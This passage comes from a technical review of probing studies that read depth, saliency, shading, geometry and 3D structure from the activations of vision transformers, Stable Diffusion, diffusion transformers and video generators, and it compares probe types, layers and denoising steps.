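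A DPT decoder, which comes from the dense prediction transformer, also combines information across locations. It arranges activations from several layers as grids of different resolutions, then merges them step by step into a finer map. Its prediction for a patch of bare wall can therefore use the vectors for the floor and the furniture.

El Banani and colleagues chose this type of probe because they see no clear reason to expect networks to encode 3D properties linearly. Linear probes suit object classes, they argue, because a good classifier ought to separate classes linearly. A network might also spread depth information over several layers, which a probe on a single layer would miss. *From Recovery to Drop-off* adds that linear scores are a poor way to compare different networks, since the scores depend on both how much depth information a network holds and how linearly it stores that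 information. The paper's main results use DPT decoders of identical size at every layer.

Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention*, trained all three kinds of probe on the same activations. They examined three large vision transformers whose training used no labels. DINOv2 learned by self-distillation, in which one copy of the network learns to match another copy's output for differently cropped views of a photograph. MAE, the masked autoencoder, learned to fill in hidden patches of a photograph pixel by pixel. iBOT combines the two approaches. The probes predicted depth on NYU photographs, with these values of δ₁:

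| Network | Linear | Per-location MLP | DPT decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.916 | 0.933 | 0.948 |
| iBOT | 0.820 | 0.838 | 0.852 |
| MAE | 0.603 | 0.639 | 0.702 |

Even the linear probe here was much larger than the one Chen and colleagues used. Its input was the activations of four layers joined together, or 4,096 numbers per patch. Zhou and colleagues give 256 depth bins as an example output, so the probe would score 256 possible distances instead of predicting one value. That would require about a million weights.

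Zhou and colleagues interpret the gain from linear to MLP as the amount of depth information stored nonlinearly within single patches, and the further gain from MLP to DPT as the amount scattered across patches. Both gains are under 0.02 for DINOv2, so they conclude that self-distillation arranges depth information in a form that can be recovered with a weighted sum. For MAE the gains are 0.036 and 0.063, which they take as evidence that filling in pixels leaves depth information spread across the image.

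### Does the decoder supply part of the answer?

A DPT decoder trained on top of a frozen network can estimate depth itself. MAE learned to reproduce pixels, so its activations probably keep a lot of detail about edges and textures. A decoder that sees the whole image could learn from the NYU labels to turn converging lines and overlapping objects into distances. Some of the 0.063 would then reflect depth that the decoder computed and that MAE need not have represented. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) uses linear probes because a nonlinear probe may solve the task independently. In its preliminary tests on language and vision-language models, larger probes scored higher, but the conclusions stayed the same.

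In one test from Huang and colleagues' study of video networks, the probe must have computed part of the answer itself. The probe has four attention blocks and DPT decoders, and one of its tasks is to estimate how the camera moved between frames. As a control, they gave it activations that DINOv2 had computed for each frame separately, so no vector in them could contain the camera's movement. The probe still scored 0.508 on videos of single objects, compared with 0.736 using activations from the best video generator, WAN2.1-14B. The score is the share of frame pairs with a camera error below a limit, averaged over limits from 0 to 30 degrees. On larger and more cluttered scenes, the control scored 0.245 and WAN2.1-14B scored 0.660. Some of the 0.508 may be informed guessing, since the camera in the object videos mostly circles the subject in a regular way. The rest has to come from the probe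 comparing frames, so a score of 0.5 from a probe of this size would be weak evidence that a video network itself represents camera movement.

But the decoder can't account for all of the performance in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. If it could estimate depth well from any reasonably detailed description of a photograph, all three networks would score about the same with it. Instead, MAE with the DPT decoder (0.702) scores far below DINOv2 with the linear probe (0.916). DINOv2's advantage over MAE shrinks only from 0.312 with linear probes to 0.246 with DPT decoders, so scattered information that a decoder can collect explains at most about a fifth of the difference. The rest reflects depth information that a decoder of this size can extract from DINOv2's activations but not from MAE's. El Banani and colleagues, who also used a DPT-style probe, concluded more bluntly that the activations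 of a smaller MAE network "do not encode depth".

The claim that MAE scatters depth information more than DINOv2 also depends on how one measures the gains. DINOv2 has little room to improve because its linear probe already scores 0.916. Compared with the linear probe, the DPT decoder cuts the share of wrong pixels by 39% for DINOv2 (from 8.4% to 5.2%) and only 25% for MAE (from 39.7% to 29.8%), so by this measure DINOv2 benefits more from the larger decoder. Sharper edges could also account for some of the gain in every network, since the linear probe and the MLP make one prediction per patch and the DPT decoder can produce finer maps.

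A larger probe can also do worse. Sanghavi compared a linear probe of 769 parameters with an MLP of 197,000 on the same vision transformer. At their best layers, the linear probe's average depth error was 87.5 centimetres and the MLP's was 92. An MLP can represent any weighted sum, so it should have done at least as well. Sanghavi attributes the result to overfitting on the 675 training photographs, but also takes it as a sign that the network encodes depth mainly linearly. That is plausible, but an overfitted MLP is weak evidence of how a well-trained one would perform. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) also reports an MLP doing worse than a linear classifier on simple word-count vectors.

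Larger probes are most useful when they fail on the same cases as a linear probe. *The Perception-Physics Paradox* (2026) found that a linear probe on DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, became much less accurate on the most intense cases in the paper's benchmark. An MLP and a small transformer showed the same drop, so it is unlikely that the linear probe was simply too weak to read the information.

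A larger probe's success should be checked against the same probe's score on an untrained network. Sanghavi ran this control for the MLP. On the untrained transformer, its error was about 112 centimetres at best, no better than the linear probe's, so the extra parameters could not produce depth by themselves. Zhou and colleagues' main comparison does not include this control for the DPT decoder. Training the decoder on an untrained copy of MAE would give a first estimate of how much depth it can recover by itself, although random weights may also destroy image detail that the trained network preserves. Training a decoder directly on the pixels would avoid that problem.

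## What probes read in Stable Diffusion while it drew

Chen and colleagues studied Stable Diffusion 1.4, which newer image generators have since surpassed. They trained 480 linear probes, one for saliency and one for depth in each of 16 layers at each of 15 steps. Comparing the probes across steps shows how early a linear probe could read the layout of the finished picture.

### Scores over the 15 steps

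The probes' performance on the 371 test pictures improved steeply over the first five steps and then levelled off. At step 5, the average Dice score for saliency was 0.84 and the average RMSE for depth was 0.53. At step 15, probes on the self-attention layers in the U-Net's decoder reached a Dice score of 0.85 and an RMSE of 0.47.

The paper gives the final depth error as 0.47 in the text and a table, but as 0.50 in the caption under the example pictures. The two numbers may come from different layers. The three layers in decoder block 2 had errors of 0.474, 0.485 and 0.522 at step 15, so 0.47 matches the best of them and 0.50 is close to their average. The difference is too small to affect the conclusions.

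The saliency probes had almost stopped improving by step 5, but the depth probes' error fell by another 11% over the remaining ten steps, in tiny changes from one step to the next. Measured against the best depth probe on an untrained copy of the generator, which had an error of 0.95, the depth probes had made about 88% of their total improvement by step 5. A saliency probe only has to separate one region from the rest, whereas a depth probe has to estimate relative distances across the whole scene, and some of those may well be settled later.

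The probes also worked on many kinds of pictures, including people, vehicles, furniture, animals and machinery. Chen and colleagues therefore think it unlikely that the probes had learned to pick out particular types of object or memorised where objects usually are. The variety is good evidence against reliance on object type, but weaker evidence against memorised positions, because very different objects can all appear near the middle of a picture.

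### What TRACER and MiDaS found in the same pictures

Chen and colleagues compared the probes with TRACER and MiDaS, the two networks that had supplied the probes' labels. They decoded the latent into pixels after every denoising step and ran both networks on the result. At step 2 the decoded picture looked like noise to a human, and TRACER found no main object in it, but the saliency probe for that step already outlined the object that would appear in the finished picture. In another example, a hotel room, the depth probe showed the room's layout by step 5, while MiDaS failed on the decoded pictures until step 11.

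The probe had a large advantage in this comparison because Chen and colleagues trained a new one for each step, on 246 pictures at that stage of denoising. TRACER and MiDaS learned from natural images, not half-denoised ones, so they can fail on a noisy picture even if it contains enough information to recover the scene. A depth estimator trained on noisy pictures might have succeeded well before step 11.

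The activations also contain information from the prompt, which enters the U-Net through cross-attention. TRACER and MiDaS received only pixels. A prompt for an armchair doesn't specify where the chair will be, but it makes a single large object near the middle quite likely.

The outside models, TRACER and MiDaS, had an advantage because they received a slightly less noisy picture. At each step, Chen and colleagues decoded the output latent, whereas the U-Net had computed its activations from the noisier input latent.

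The choice of what to decode matters too. Chen and colleagues decoded latents that still contained noise, but the U-Net's noise estimate can also be used to guess the finished picture at any step. Rearranging the mixing formula xₜ = aₜ·x₀ + bₜ·ε gives

x̂₀ = (xₜ − bₜ·ε̂) / aₜ.

Early guesses of this kind tend to be blurry rather than noisy, and a viewer may make out a rough layout in them sooner. Whether the network has a layout before anyone can see it depends partly on which intermediate picture the viewer gets.

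*Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* makes a fairer comparison on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, between a language model that reads activations and a vision-language model of similar size that answers the same questions from the decoded x̂₀. The activation reader was more accurate at all three steps tested (6, 13 and 21 of 28), especially at step 6. Half of the 6,000 test questions were about details the prompt didn't specify, such as the colour of the letter in a picture made from the prompt "capital letter a".

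The results also suggest that object placement, lighting and viewpoint settle earlier than textures, clothing and colours. Between steps 6 and 21, accuracy improved much less on the first three than on the last three, so the activations already contained much of the information about placement, lighting and viewpoint at step 6. This fits the early rise in Chen and colleagues' scores.

This comparison is still somewhat uneven. The activation reader was trained on 500,000 generation runs, with a separate version for each step, while the vision-language model had no special training on blurry intermediate pictures. Another language model judged the answers, and nobody checked its judgements against human ones.

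The probes' scores don't depend on these comparisons. A third of the way through generation, a weighted sum of the activations at each location predicted the final saliency mask with a Dice score of 0.84, which is strong evidence that the activations contain the layout early. The failures of TRACER and MiDaS are much weaker evidence that the layout is missing from the noisy picture.

### The autoencoder and the convolutional layers

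The U-Net works on a compressed picture, so depth might already be easy to read from the compressed format, and the U-Net could just be passing it along. Chen and colleagues tested this by probing a self-attention layer in the variational autoencoder (VAE).

| Step | Network | Saliency (Dice, higher is better) | Depth (RMSE, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | U-Net | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| 5 | VAE | 0.15 | 0.96 |
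| 15 | U-Net | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| 15 | VAE | 0.71 | 0.84 |

At step 5 the VAE probes found essentially nothing. Their Dice score was 0.15, and marking every pixel as object would score higher unless the objects typically cover less than about 8% of the picture. The probes were probably labelling almost everything as background, which is the safest guess with little information if most pixels are background.

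At step 15 the latent is clean, and the saliency score is much better. The main object often differs from its surroundings in colour or sharpness, and the VAE has to preserve both to reproduce the picture. Depth is still much harder to read from the latent than from the U-Net's activations, with an error of 0.84 compared with 0.47. The latent must contain depth information, since MiDaS can estimate depth from the decoded picture, but a linear probe can't easily use it.

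The VAE result at step 5 has the same weakness as the comparison with MiDaS, because the VAE was trained to decode clean latents and may decode noisy ones badly. The result at step 15 is more convincing, because by then the latent is the kind the VAE was trained to decode.

In a preliminary study, Chen and colleagues also probed the U-Net's convolutional layers. Probes there generally scored lower than in the self-attention layers, and the scores started to improve only where the grid had shrunk to 8 × 8. They attribute this to the small area each convolution covers. A 3 × 3 filter on the 64 × 64 grid covers 24 × 24 pixels of the finished picture. On the 8 × 8 grid it covers 192 × 192 pixels, or 14% of the picture, which is enough to compare an object with some of its surroundings.

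This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. Convolutional and self-attention layers alternate in most of the U-Net, so many convolutions receive activations that already combine information from the whole picture. By the time the grid has shrunk to 8 × 8, the activations have passed through six self-attention layers. Those layers could contribute as much to the better scores there as the filter's wider reach does. A researcher could separate the two effects by switching off the attention layers and probing the convolutions again, although this would also damage the picture.

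### Depth in a generator of bedrooms and churches

In *DAG*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2022) had independently read depth from diffusion models that work directly on pixels. One of their models generated bedrooms and another churches. They wanted to make the pictures more geometrically plausible, which required a depth estimate at almost every denoising step.

The probe was a small MLP applied at each location. It took as input the concatenated activations of five U-Net decoder layers and the step number, so one probe could work at many steps. The labels came from running DPT, a depth estimator, on photographs. The probe was nearly as accurate with 100 labelled photographs as with 1,000, which suggests that the activations already represented depth in a form that was easy to extract.

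Chen and colleagues describe this as evidence of a nonlinear depth representation and their own result as evidence of a simpler, linear one. But Kim and colleagues had adapted the MLP from earlier work on labelling image regions, and their success with it doesn't imply that a linear probe would have failed. The two generators may therefore store depth similarly.

The two groups' findings on timing seem at first to conflict. Kim and colleagues found no useful depth information at t ≥ 800, on a scale from 1 to 1,000, so they trained their probe only on less noisy inputs. The range they excluded is the noisiest fifth of the process, roughly the first three of Chen and colleagues' 15 steps. Chen and colleagues' saliency probe outlined the main object during one of those three steps.

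The difference may arise because separating an object from its background is easier than estimating depth, and because Stable Diffusion also has a prompt to work from. The training data may matter more. Kim and colleagues trained the probe on photographs mixed with noise, and at t ≥ 800 very little of the photograph is left for the network to recover. When a network generates its own picture, the layout may already be set at the same noise level.

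Kim and colleagues then used the depth estimates to steer generation. One method compared the estimate from all five layers with a cruder estimate from a single layer, and adjusted the noisy picture to bring the two closer together. The other used a small diffusion model trained on depth maps to push the estimated depth towards more typical maps. To score the results, they measured the distance between the depth maps of generated pictures and those of real ones. With both methods combined, the distance fell from 15.71 to 13.93 for bedrooms and from 17.69 to 17.31 for churches.

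The bedroom result suggests the estimates were good enough to be useful, but the gain for churches is very small. A DPT model also produced the depth maps for this evaluation, so part of the gain may come from pictures that suit DPT particularly well.

### A replication with shading

In *From Pixels to Pictures*, a student project at the University of California San Diego, Kulkarni, Tsai and colleagues repeated the probing experiment and added a third property, shading. Shading is how light or dark the illumination makes each part of a scene, regardless of the surface's colour. They trained the shading probes on labels from Intrinsic, a network that separates shading from surface colour.

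Their best layer gave these scores at the last step:

| Property | Measure | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | Dice | 0.85 |
| Depth | Rank correlation | 0.71 |
| Depth | Linear correlation | 0.74 |
| Shading | Rank correlation | 0.62 |
| Shading | Linear correlation | 0.64 |

The saliency score is the same as in the original study. The depth scores can't be compared directly, because Kulkarni and colleagues used correlations instead of RMSE. Rank correlation measures whether the probe puts the pixels in the right order from near to far, and linear correlation measures how closely its values follow a straight-line relationship with the labels. For both, 1 is a perfect match. A linear correlation of 0.74 means that the predictions account for about 55% of the variation in the labels, so the depth maps are informative but far from exact. (The text of the project gives 0.84 instead, which would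 be about 71%.)

In the paper's example, the probe's output showed all three properties by step 3, while TRACER, MiDaS and Intrinsic needed the picture decoded at about step 10. The table covers only the last step, so the evidence that shading appears as early as depth comes from example pictures.

Kulkarni and colleagues also tested whether VGG-16, an image classifier, could recognise the object in the decoded pictures before a person could. For a picture made from the prompt "lemon", the classifier's top answer was "dishrag" for the first four steps, then answers such as "water bottle" and "honeycomb", and "lemon" only at step 11. For most pictures, it identified the object correctly from around step 12, much later than the students had expected. Like TRACER and MiDaS, VGG-16 was trained on ordinary photographs, so this result has the same limitation as the original comparison.

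The replication makes a coding mistake in the original study less likely. It is weaker evidence that the result holds for other pictures, because it used the same version of Stable Diffusion and presumably the same pictures. It used 617, the same number Chen and colleagues had left after filtering.

*Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) offers some evidence from newer generators. It used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, to display activations from Stable Diffusion 2 and two sizes of Stable Diffusion 3.5 as colours. In the middle and later layers of Stable Diffusion 2, the layout and the outlines of large objects became stable 20 to 30% of the way through generation, or around steps 3 to 5 of a 15-step run. The 3.5 models, which are diffusion transformers, showed a similar pattern.

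This method needs no labels, so the pattern can't be something a probe learned from MiDaS or TRACER. But a person has to judge from the pictures when the layout looks stable. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) used sparse autoencoders and also found that composition appears early in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

### Human ratings of objects

Depth and saliency vary across a picture. *CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion* (Braunstein, Toneva and Ilg, 2025) tested whether the activations also predict what people think about an object as a whole. The prompts were 1,000 single nouns, such as "bear". At least three people had rated each noun from 1 to 5 on 229 attributes, with questions such as "is it dangerous?" and "does it have corners?".

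They recorded activations from Stable Diffusion's text encoder, which comes from CLIP, and from the U-Net's bottleneck and output at each of 50 denoising steps. They trained a separate linear probe for each attribute, with a penalty on large weights, and tested it on nouns outside its training set. To check whether the predictions were better than chance, they shuffled the human ratings 2,500 times and compared the errors.

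On the final latent, 99.74% of the probes passed this test. The test is easy to pass, since a probe can beat shuffled ratings and still be fairly inaccurate. The probes' error was more informative. It was lowest at the last layer of the text encoder, roughly constant in the bottleneck, and higher at the U-Net's output, where it grew over the early steps before levelling off. Braunstein and colleagues conclude that the human-like knowledge about objects comes from CLIP, and that the denoising process mainly turns it into a picture.

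The design of the experiment makes this result likely. The ratings belong to the noun, so every picture of a bear has the same label for "is it dangerous?". The prompt is that noun, so the text encoder starts with everything needed to identify the label, and the U-Net can't add anything about it. But the layout can differ between two runs with the prompt "bear" if they start from different latents, even though the text encoder's output is identical. The study is therefore compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding that the U-Net holds a map of the particular scene it is generating.

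Braunstein and colleagues were surprised that attributes related to physical form and appearance were harder to predict than others, such as "do you love it?". They take this as a sign that Stable Diffusion represents spatial relationships poorly. But "does it have corners?" is about a type of object, and a probe could predict the answer poorly even if the network accurately represents where each object is in the picture.

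The comparison also uses RMSE on the raw ratings. If nearly all nouns have the same rating on an attribute, a probe can get a low error by always predicting that rating. Widely spread ratings leave more room for error, so part of the gap between the two groups could come from how much their ratings vary. Braunstein and colleagues plan to collect ratings of individual generated pictures, which would also make it possible to test attributes that differ between pictures of the same noun.

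## Which layers, steps and models make image structure easiest to read

Stable Diffusion's activations became much easier to read over the first five of its 15 denoising steps. Across layers, probe scores in many image networks rise at first, peak before the end and then fall. A researcher who probes only the last layer may therefore conclude that a network holds little information about scene depth, even though a probe on its middle layers would have produced a good depth map.

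### A classifier, layer by layer

The layer-by-layer profile is easiest to see in a vision transformer, because its grid stays the same size throughout. In April 2026, Sanghavi published scores for each layer of a ViT-B/16 trained only to sort photographs into about 21,000 categories. Linear probes predicted whether each patch contained an edge and how far away its contents were. Layer 0 is the input to the first of the 12 blocks.

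The score for edges is average precision, which comes from ranking all patches from the highest probe output to the lowest. For each patch that contains an edge, precision is the share of patches ranked at or above it that contain edges. The score is the average of these shares. If two of five patches contain edges and the probe ranks them first and third, the shares are 1 and 2/3, and the average precision is 0.83. A random ranking would score about 0.34 on the test photographs, because 34% of their patches contain an edge.

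| Layer | Edges (average precision, higher is better) | Depth (average error in metres, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.456 | 1.127 |
| 3 | 0.817 | 1.076 |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.875 |
| 6 | 0.832 | 0.878 |
| 8 | 0.803 | 0.875 |
| 12 | 0.617 | 0.992 |

At layer 0, a patch's vector describes only its own pixels and position. The edge probe found 92% of the true edges at that layer, but only because it labelled more than four fifths of all patches as edges, and just 37% of those labelled patches were correct. By layer 6, it found 89% of the true edges, and 64% of the patches it labelled as edges were correct.

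Sanghavi's central claim is that edges are easiest to read at layers 5 and 6, and depth at layer 8. Sanghavi suggests that depth comes later because it depends on cues from the whole picture, such as converging walls, which attention needs several layers to combine. But the depth scores don't clearly support this order, since the average error is the same at layers 5 and 8 and the root mean square errors differ by only 2 millimetres. The paper also reports the same gap between edges and depth for MLP probes, but those did best at layers 6 and 7 for edges and at layer 6 for depth.

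How early each probe improves is better evidence of whether edges or depth become readable first than where each probe peaks. After three blocks, the edge probe had made 96% of its total improvement over layer 0, and the depth probe only 20%. The depth probe then caught up in a single block, its error falling to 0.887 metres at layer 4. So depth probably becomes readable later than edges in this network, but perhaps by only a block or so. The comparison is rough because the two curves come from different photographs and use different measures.

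Both scores get worse towards the output. At layer 12 the edge score is barely above that of an untrained copy of the network, while the depth error, at 99 centimetres, is still lower than at layer 3. Sanghavi's explanation is that the last blocks specialise in telling categories apart and discard spatial detail. Part of the decline may have a simpler cause. A standard ViT-B/16 classifies a photograph from its extra classification vector alone, so the patch vectors that leave the last block don't affect the answer, and training doesn't reward the network for keeping information in them.

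### The late fall in diffusion transformers

Image generators show a similar profile, which researchers usually explain as a change from coarse to fine, with early layers encoding the overall arrangement and later ones encoding smaller and smaller details. A probe would then do best at the layer whose level of detail suits its task. This explanation makes sense for the second half of a U-Net, where the grids get finer. A diffusion transformer keeps the same grid throughout, so its architecture doesn't force this change.

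Meng and colleagues argued in October 2026 that the coarse-to-fine account has little evidence in diffusion transformers, and that the late fall has at least one other major cause. Their explanation depends on what the network has to output. The original diffusion models predict the noise ε, but others predict the clean picture x₀ or the difference u = ε − x₀. Any of the three is enough for denoising, because the other two can be calculated from it and the noisy input.

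They trained a series of diffusion transformers on ImageNet photographs, mostly for 200,000 steps each. They kept the architecture fixed and varied the prediction target and how much each noise level counted in the loss. Their main probe looked for matching points in photographs of different objects, such as the left wings of two birds. It had no trained part and chose the patch with the most similar vector. The results therefore concern matching object parts and may not hold for scene depth.

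They divide the layers into three phases. In the preparation phase, the network extracts the noise, the clean picture or both from its input and stores them in separate directions of the running sum. In the rising phase, it builds an abstract description of the picture's content, which the matching probe detects. In the descent phase, it combines this description with the stored noise and picture to form the prediction target, and writes the target into the running sum. The description is still there, but the target obscures it.

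Setting what the MLPs added in the first-phase layers to zero raised the network's prediction error from 0.385 to 0.418, yet matching improved. Removing what the attention layers added had almost no effect on the error (0.386). Removing the additions from the same number of layers in the rising phase raised the error to 0.426 and made matching worse. The early MLPs thus seem to supply something necessary for the output but not for the matching probe. This is fairly good evidence that preparation and description are separate processes, although setting activations to zero can disturb a network in unintended ways.

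For the descent phase, Meng and colleagues added one trained linear layer to the matching probe. Scores improved everywhere, but most in the late layers, where the linear layer recovered much of the loss. Two other linear corrections had a similar effect: whitening, which evens out how much the activations vary in different directions, and a fitted map from each layer's activations to those of the peak layer. Much of the information was therefore still present and linearly readable. Meng and colleagues accept that a change from coarse to fine could also be happening, so the experiment supports an additional cause without ruling out the earlier explanation.

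In Sanghavi's classifier, the edge score fell from 0.833 to 0.617 even with a trained linear probe, which this explanation doesn't directly account for. Such a probe can learn to ignore directions that hold an unrelated signal, so covering the edge information in this way should not hurt it much. The late blocks must have removed some of the edge information, written over the directions that held it, or changed it into a form that a weighted sum can't read.

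#### Effects of the training target

If the network's preparation phase computes what the output requires, it should be longer for a target that mixes noise and picture than for either alone. Meng and colleagues found that the phase was longest for mixed targets and became shorter as the target approached pure noise or pure picture. The pattern was only roughly symmetric, and they could not explain why noise and picture behave differently. They suspected the factor that rescales the latents, but correcting it didn't remove the difference.

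It is unclear whether the prediction target alone determines what the network prepares. One study replaced either the noise part or the picture part of what the early MLP layers add to the activations with random numbers, then measured the prediction error. In the network that predicts noise, replacing the noise part did slightly more damage at both noise levels tested. In the network that predicts the clean picture, replacing the picture part did more damage at the higher noise level (0.838 against 0.771), and the two replacements did about equal damage at the lower one. The study concludes that both the target and the noise level of the input probably matter.

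Some combinations of target and loss produced a much lower peak. One was a network trained to predict noise, with an emphasis on very noisy inputs. Noise is easy to predict when the input is almost pure noise, so this training does little to make the network form a description of the picture. But a low peak didn't always mean bad pictures. The researchers measured picture quality by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures; lower is better. A network that predicts the clean picture had a low peak under evenly balanced training, yet its FID of 60.6 was the best of the six networks compared. A generator can apparently do well without forming the kind of description this probe detects.

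The noise level at which a trained network was probed mattered less. It changed the height of the peak but hardly changed which layer it occurred in, so a researcher could choose a layer at one noise level and expect it to work well at others.

#### Predicting where to align a network

The account also predicts which layer will work best for REPA. This method speeds up the training of diffusion transformers by adding a loss that pulls the activations of one chosen layer towards those of DINOv2. Developers usually choose that layer by trial and error. Meng and colleagues noticed that the best published choice lay near the end of the preparation phase, so they measured where that phase ended in one of their own networks and placed the loss there.

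After 200,000 training steps, the preparation phase ended at layer 9. Aligning layer 9 throughout training worked almost as well as aligning the best fixed layer. Earlier in training, the phase had ended at a later layer, so the researchers moved the alignment loss during a run of 100,000 steps. They started at layer 13 and switched to layer 11 after 30,000 steps, layer 10 after 40,000 and layer 9 after 50,000. This gave an FID of 11.43, better than any fixed layer they tried. Layer 11 throughout gave 12.31, and layer 7 gave 13.4. Moving the loss in the opposite direction gave 12.33, so movement alone doesn't explain the gain.

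The result is useful, but the gain is less than one point of FID in one network. It also tests the early part of the account more than the disputed part. Which layer works well for REPA depends on where the description of the picture starts to form, while the dispute with the coarse-to-fine account is about why scores fall later. Meng and colleagues add that their networks are much smaller than current generators such as FLUX and Qwen-Image, and that every probe has its own biases.

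### Seven properties in annotated photographs

Zhan and colleagues used the same protocol to compare many properties and networks. For each property, they choose a collection of photographs annotated for it and turn the annotations into yes-or-no questions about two regions, A and B. They then train a linear classifier for every layer and, in Stable Diffusion, for noise levels 20 steps apart on the scale from 1 to 1,000. They pick the combination that does best on 100 validation photographs and evaluate it on the test set.

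For questions whose answer stays the same when regions A and B are swapped, such as "are A and B on the same plane?", the classifier uses |v_A − v_B|, the absolute value of each component of the difference. The signed difference v_A − v_B, which the depth classifier uses, wouldn't work because swapping the regions reverses its sign. The classifier is linear in the absolute differences but not in the activations, so success on these questions is not quite the same as being linearly readable.

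The table gives the best noise level for Stable Diffusion and the test scores of three networks. Scores are AUC in percent, and random guessing gives 50.

| Question | Best t | Stable Diffusion | DINOv2 | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are A and B on the same plane? | 360 | 96.3 | 94.5 | 92.3 |
| Are they on perpendicular planes? | 160 | 86.0 | 82.1 | 71.8 |
| Are they made of the same material? | 20 | 83.6 | 83.5 | 78.7 |
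| Does B support A? | 120 | 92.1 | 92.8 | 90.6 |
| Is B the shadow of A? | 160 | 95.4 | 95.8 | 94.9 |
| Are they parts of one object with something in front of it? | 180 | 84.8 | 84.4 | 81.2 |
| Is A farther away than B? | 60 | 99.6 | 99.7 | 99.2 |

Zhan and colleagues conclude that Stable Diffusion and DINOv2 are good at scene geometry, support, shadows and depth, and weaker on material and occlusion (the question about parts of one object). However, Stable Diffusion scores only 1.2 points higher on perpendicular planes, which count as geometry, than on occlusion. The perpendicular-plane and depth tasks are also easier than their questions suggest, because the researchers left out angles close to but not exactly 90 degrees and regions at similar distances.

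The lower scores for material and occlusion may only mean that a linear classifier can't read these properties, as Zhan and colleagues point out. Averaging all the vectors in a region could also hide information. For example, knowing where the outlines of two visible parts of a sofa would meet behind the person sitting on it may help determine whether the parts belong together, but an average contains little information about outlines.

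#### The best layers and noise levels

The second of the four blocks in the U-Net's decoder was the best place to read all seven properties in Stable Diffusion. Chen and colleagues' depth probes had also done well on the self-attention layers of this block. The two studies used different pictures, labels and probes, so their agreement suggests that this block is a good starting point for probing spatial properties in Stable Diffusion.

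The best noise levels only partly follow a coarse-to-fine order. Whether two regions share a plane depends on the large-scale layout and was easiest to read at t = 360. Material depends on fine texture and was easiest to read from an almost clean photograph, at t = 20. Depth, at t = 60, doesn't fit this order, but its validation score was 99.2, so small random differences could have decided which noise level scored highest. All these results come from photographs with added noise, so they provide little evidence about when a property forms during generation.

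In most of the other networks, too, image properties were easiest to read before the last layer. Depth was easiest to read at layer 32 of 48 in OpenCLIP, layer 30 of 40 in DINOv2, and layer 7 of 12 in DINOv1. However, shadows were easiest to read at layer 2 in DINOv1, and support was easiest to read at the last layer in DINOv2. VQGAN, an image generator that produces pictures piece by piece, did best on depth at layer 45 of 48 but on the other six properties at layer 14 or earlier. It also had the lowest test scores on every property. Probing two thirds of the way through is therefore a reasonable first guess, but a researcher should still search the layers for each network and property.

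A follow-up test showed that estimating distances is harder than ranking them. Zhan and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to produce full depth maps from the frozen Stable Diffusion activations that had given an AUC of 99.6% for ranking pairs of regions. Its predictions were within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance for 80.8% of pixels, compared with only 51.0% when they trained the same network on ResNet-50 activations.

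### Video generators

A video shows the same scene from several viewpoints, so a video network could represent the scene's three-dimensional shape as well as the distances in each frame. Huang and colleagues tested this in December 2025 by having their probe predict the position of every visible point in one coordinate system shared by all frames. Unlike depth maps of individual frames, these positions can be correct only if the frames fit together.

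They compared video generators with DINOv2, which processed each frame separately, and with V-JEPA, a video network trained to predict missing parts of a video in terms of its own activations. They also included Fast3R, which learned directly from 3D data. The table shows errors after rescaling every scene to a standard size, so the numbers are not distances. (The point errors are also multiplied by ten.)

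| Network | Objects: points | Objects: depth | Larger scenes: points | Larger scenes: depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.559 | 0.209 | 2.814 | 0.534 |
| V-JEPA | 0.439 | 0.214 | 1.576 | 0.613 |
| CogVideoX | 0.485 | 0.231 | 1.748 | 0.608 |
| Open-Sora 2.0 | 0.391 | 0.196 | 1.306 | 0.445 |
| WAN2.1-14B | 0.284 | 0.151 | 1.051 | 0.323 |
| Fast3R | 0.262 | 0.145 | 1.379 | 0.514 |

DINOv2 is better than V-JEPA and CogVideoX at depth but has the worst point errors on both collections. This makes sense because a single frame often contains enough cues for depth, whereas placing points in a shared coordinate system requires comparing frames. WAN2.1-14B is close behind Fast3R on single objects and ahead of it on larger scenes. Fast3R was trained on the object collection but not on the scenes, which may explain why it leads only on objects.

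Larger networks weren't always better. WAN's point error was 23% lower with 14 billion parameters than with 1.3 billion, but CogVideoX's was slightly higher with 5 billion than with 2 billion. The larger WAN was also trained on additional high-quality videos, so its size may not be the reason for the improvement. Extra training with 3D data, mostly from synthetic scenes, turned CogVideoX into Aether, which had a lower point error on larger scenes (1.566) but a higher one on single objects (0.501).

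Huang and colleagues found that the middle layers worked best in every video generator they tested, at a low noise level but not the lowest. They suggest that the late layers specialise in producing each frame's colours, and that very clean inputs make denoising too easy for the network to need much information about the scene. They tested only three layers and four noise levels, so the results show the best layer and noise level only roughly.

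DINOv2, V-JEPA and Fast3R did best at their last layer. For DINOv2, this seems to conflict with Zhan and colleagues' finding that depth was easiest to read three quarters of the way through the network. The difference may arise because the video probe has attention layers, whereas Zhan and colleagues' probe is a linear classifier. The best layer for a property may therefore depend on the probe as well as the network.

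### Networks trained to reconstruct scenes

Networks trained to output 3D geometry should be less likely to lose it in their last layers. Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025) probed three such networks, DUSt3R, VGGT and Depth Anything 3, in *On Geometric Understanding and Learned Priors in Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction Models*. Each estimates a scene's shape and the camera positions from several pictures in one pass.

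The probes predicted the fundamental matrix F, which describes how two views of a scene relate to each other. A point in the first picture could lie at any distance along a ray from the camera. The second camera sees that ray as a line, and the matching point has to be somewhere on it. If x₁ and x₂ are the coordinates of the same point in the two pictures, with a 1 added as a third component, then

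x₂ᵀ F x₁ = 0.

The three networks were not trained to output this matrix, but they do learn to estimate the camera positions and settings that determine it. The probe was a small MLP, scored by the approximate distance in pixels between the matching points and where F placed them. Linear probes had higher errors but showed the same trends.

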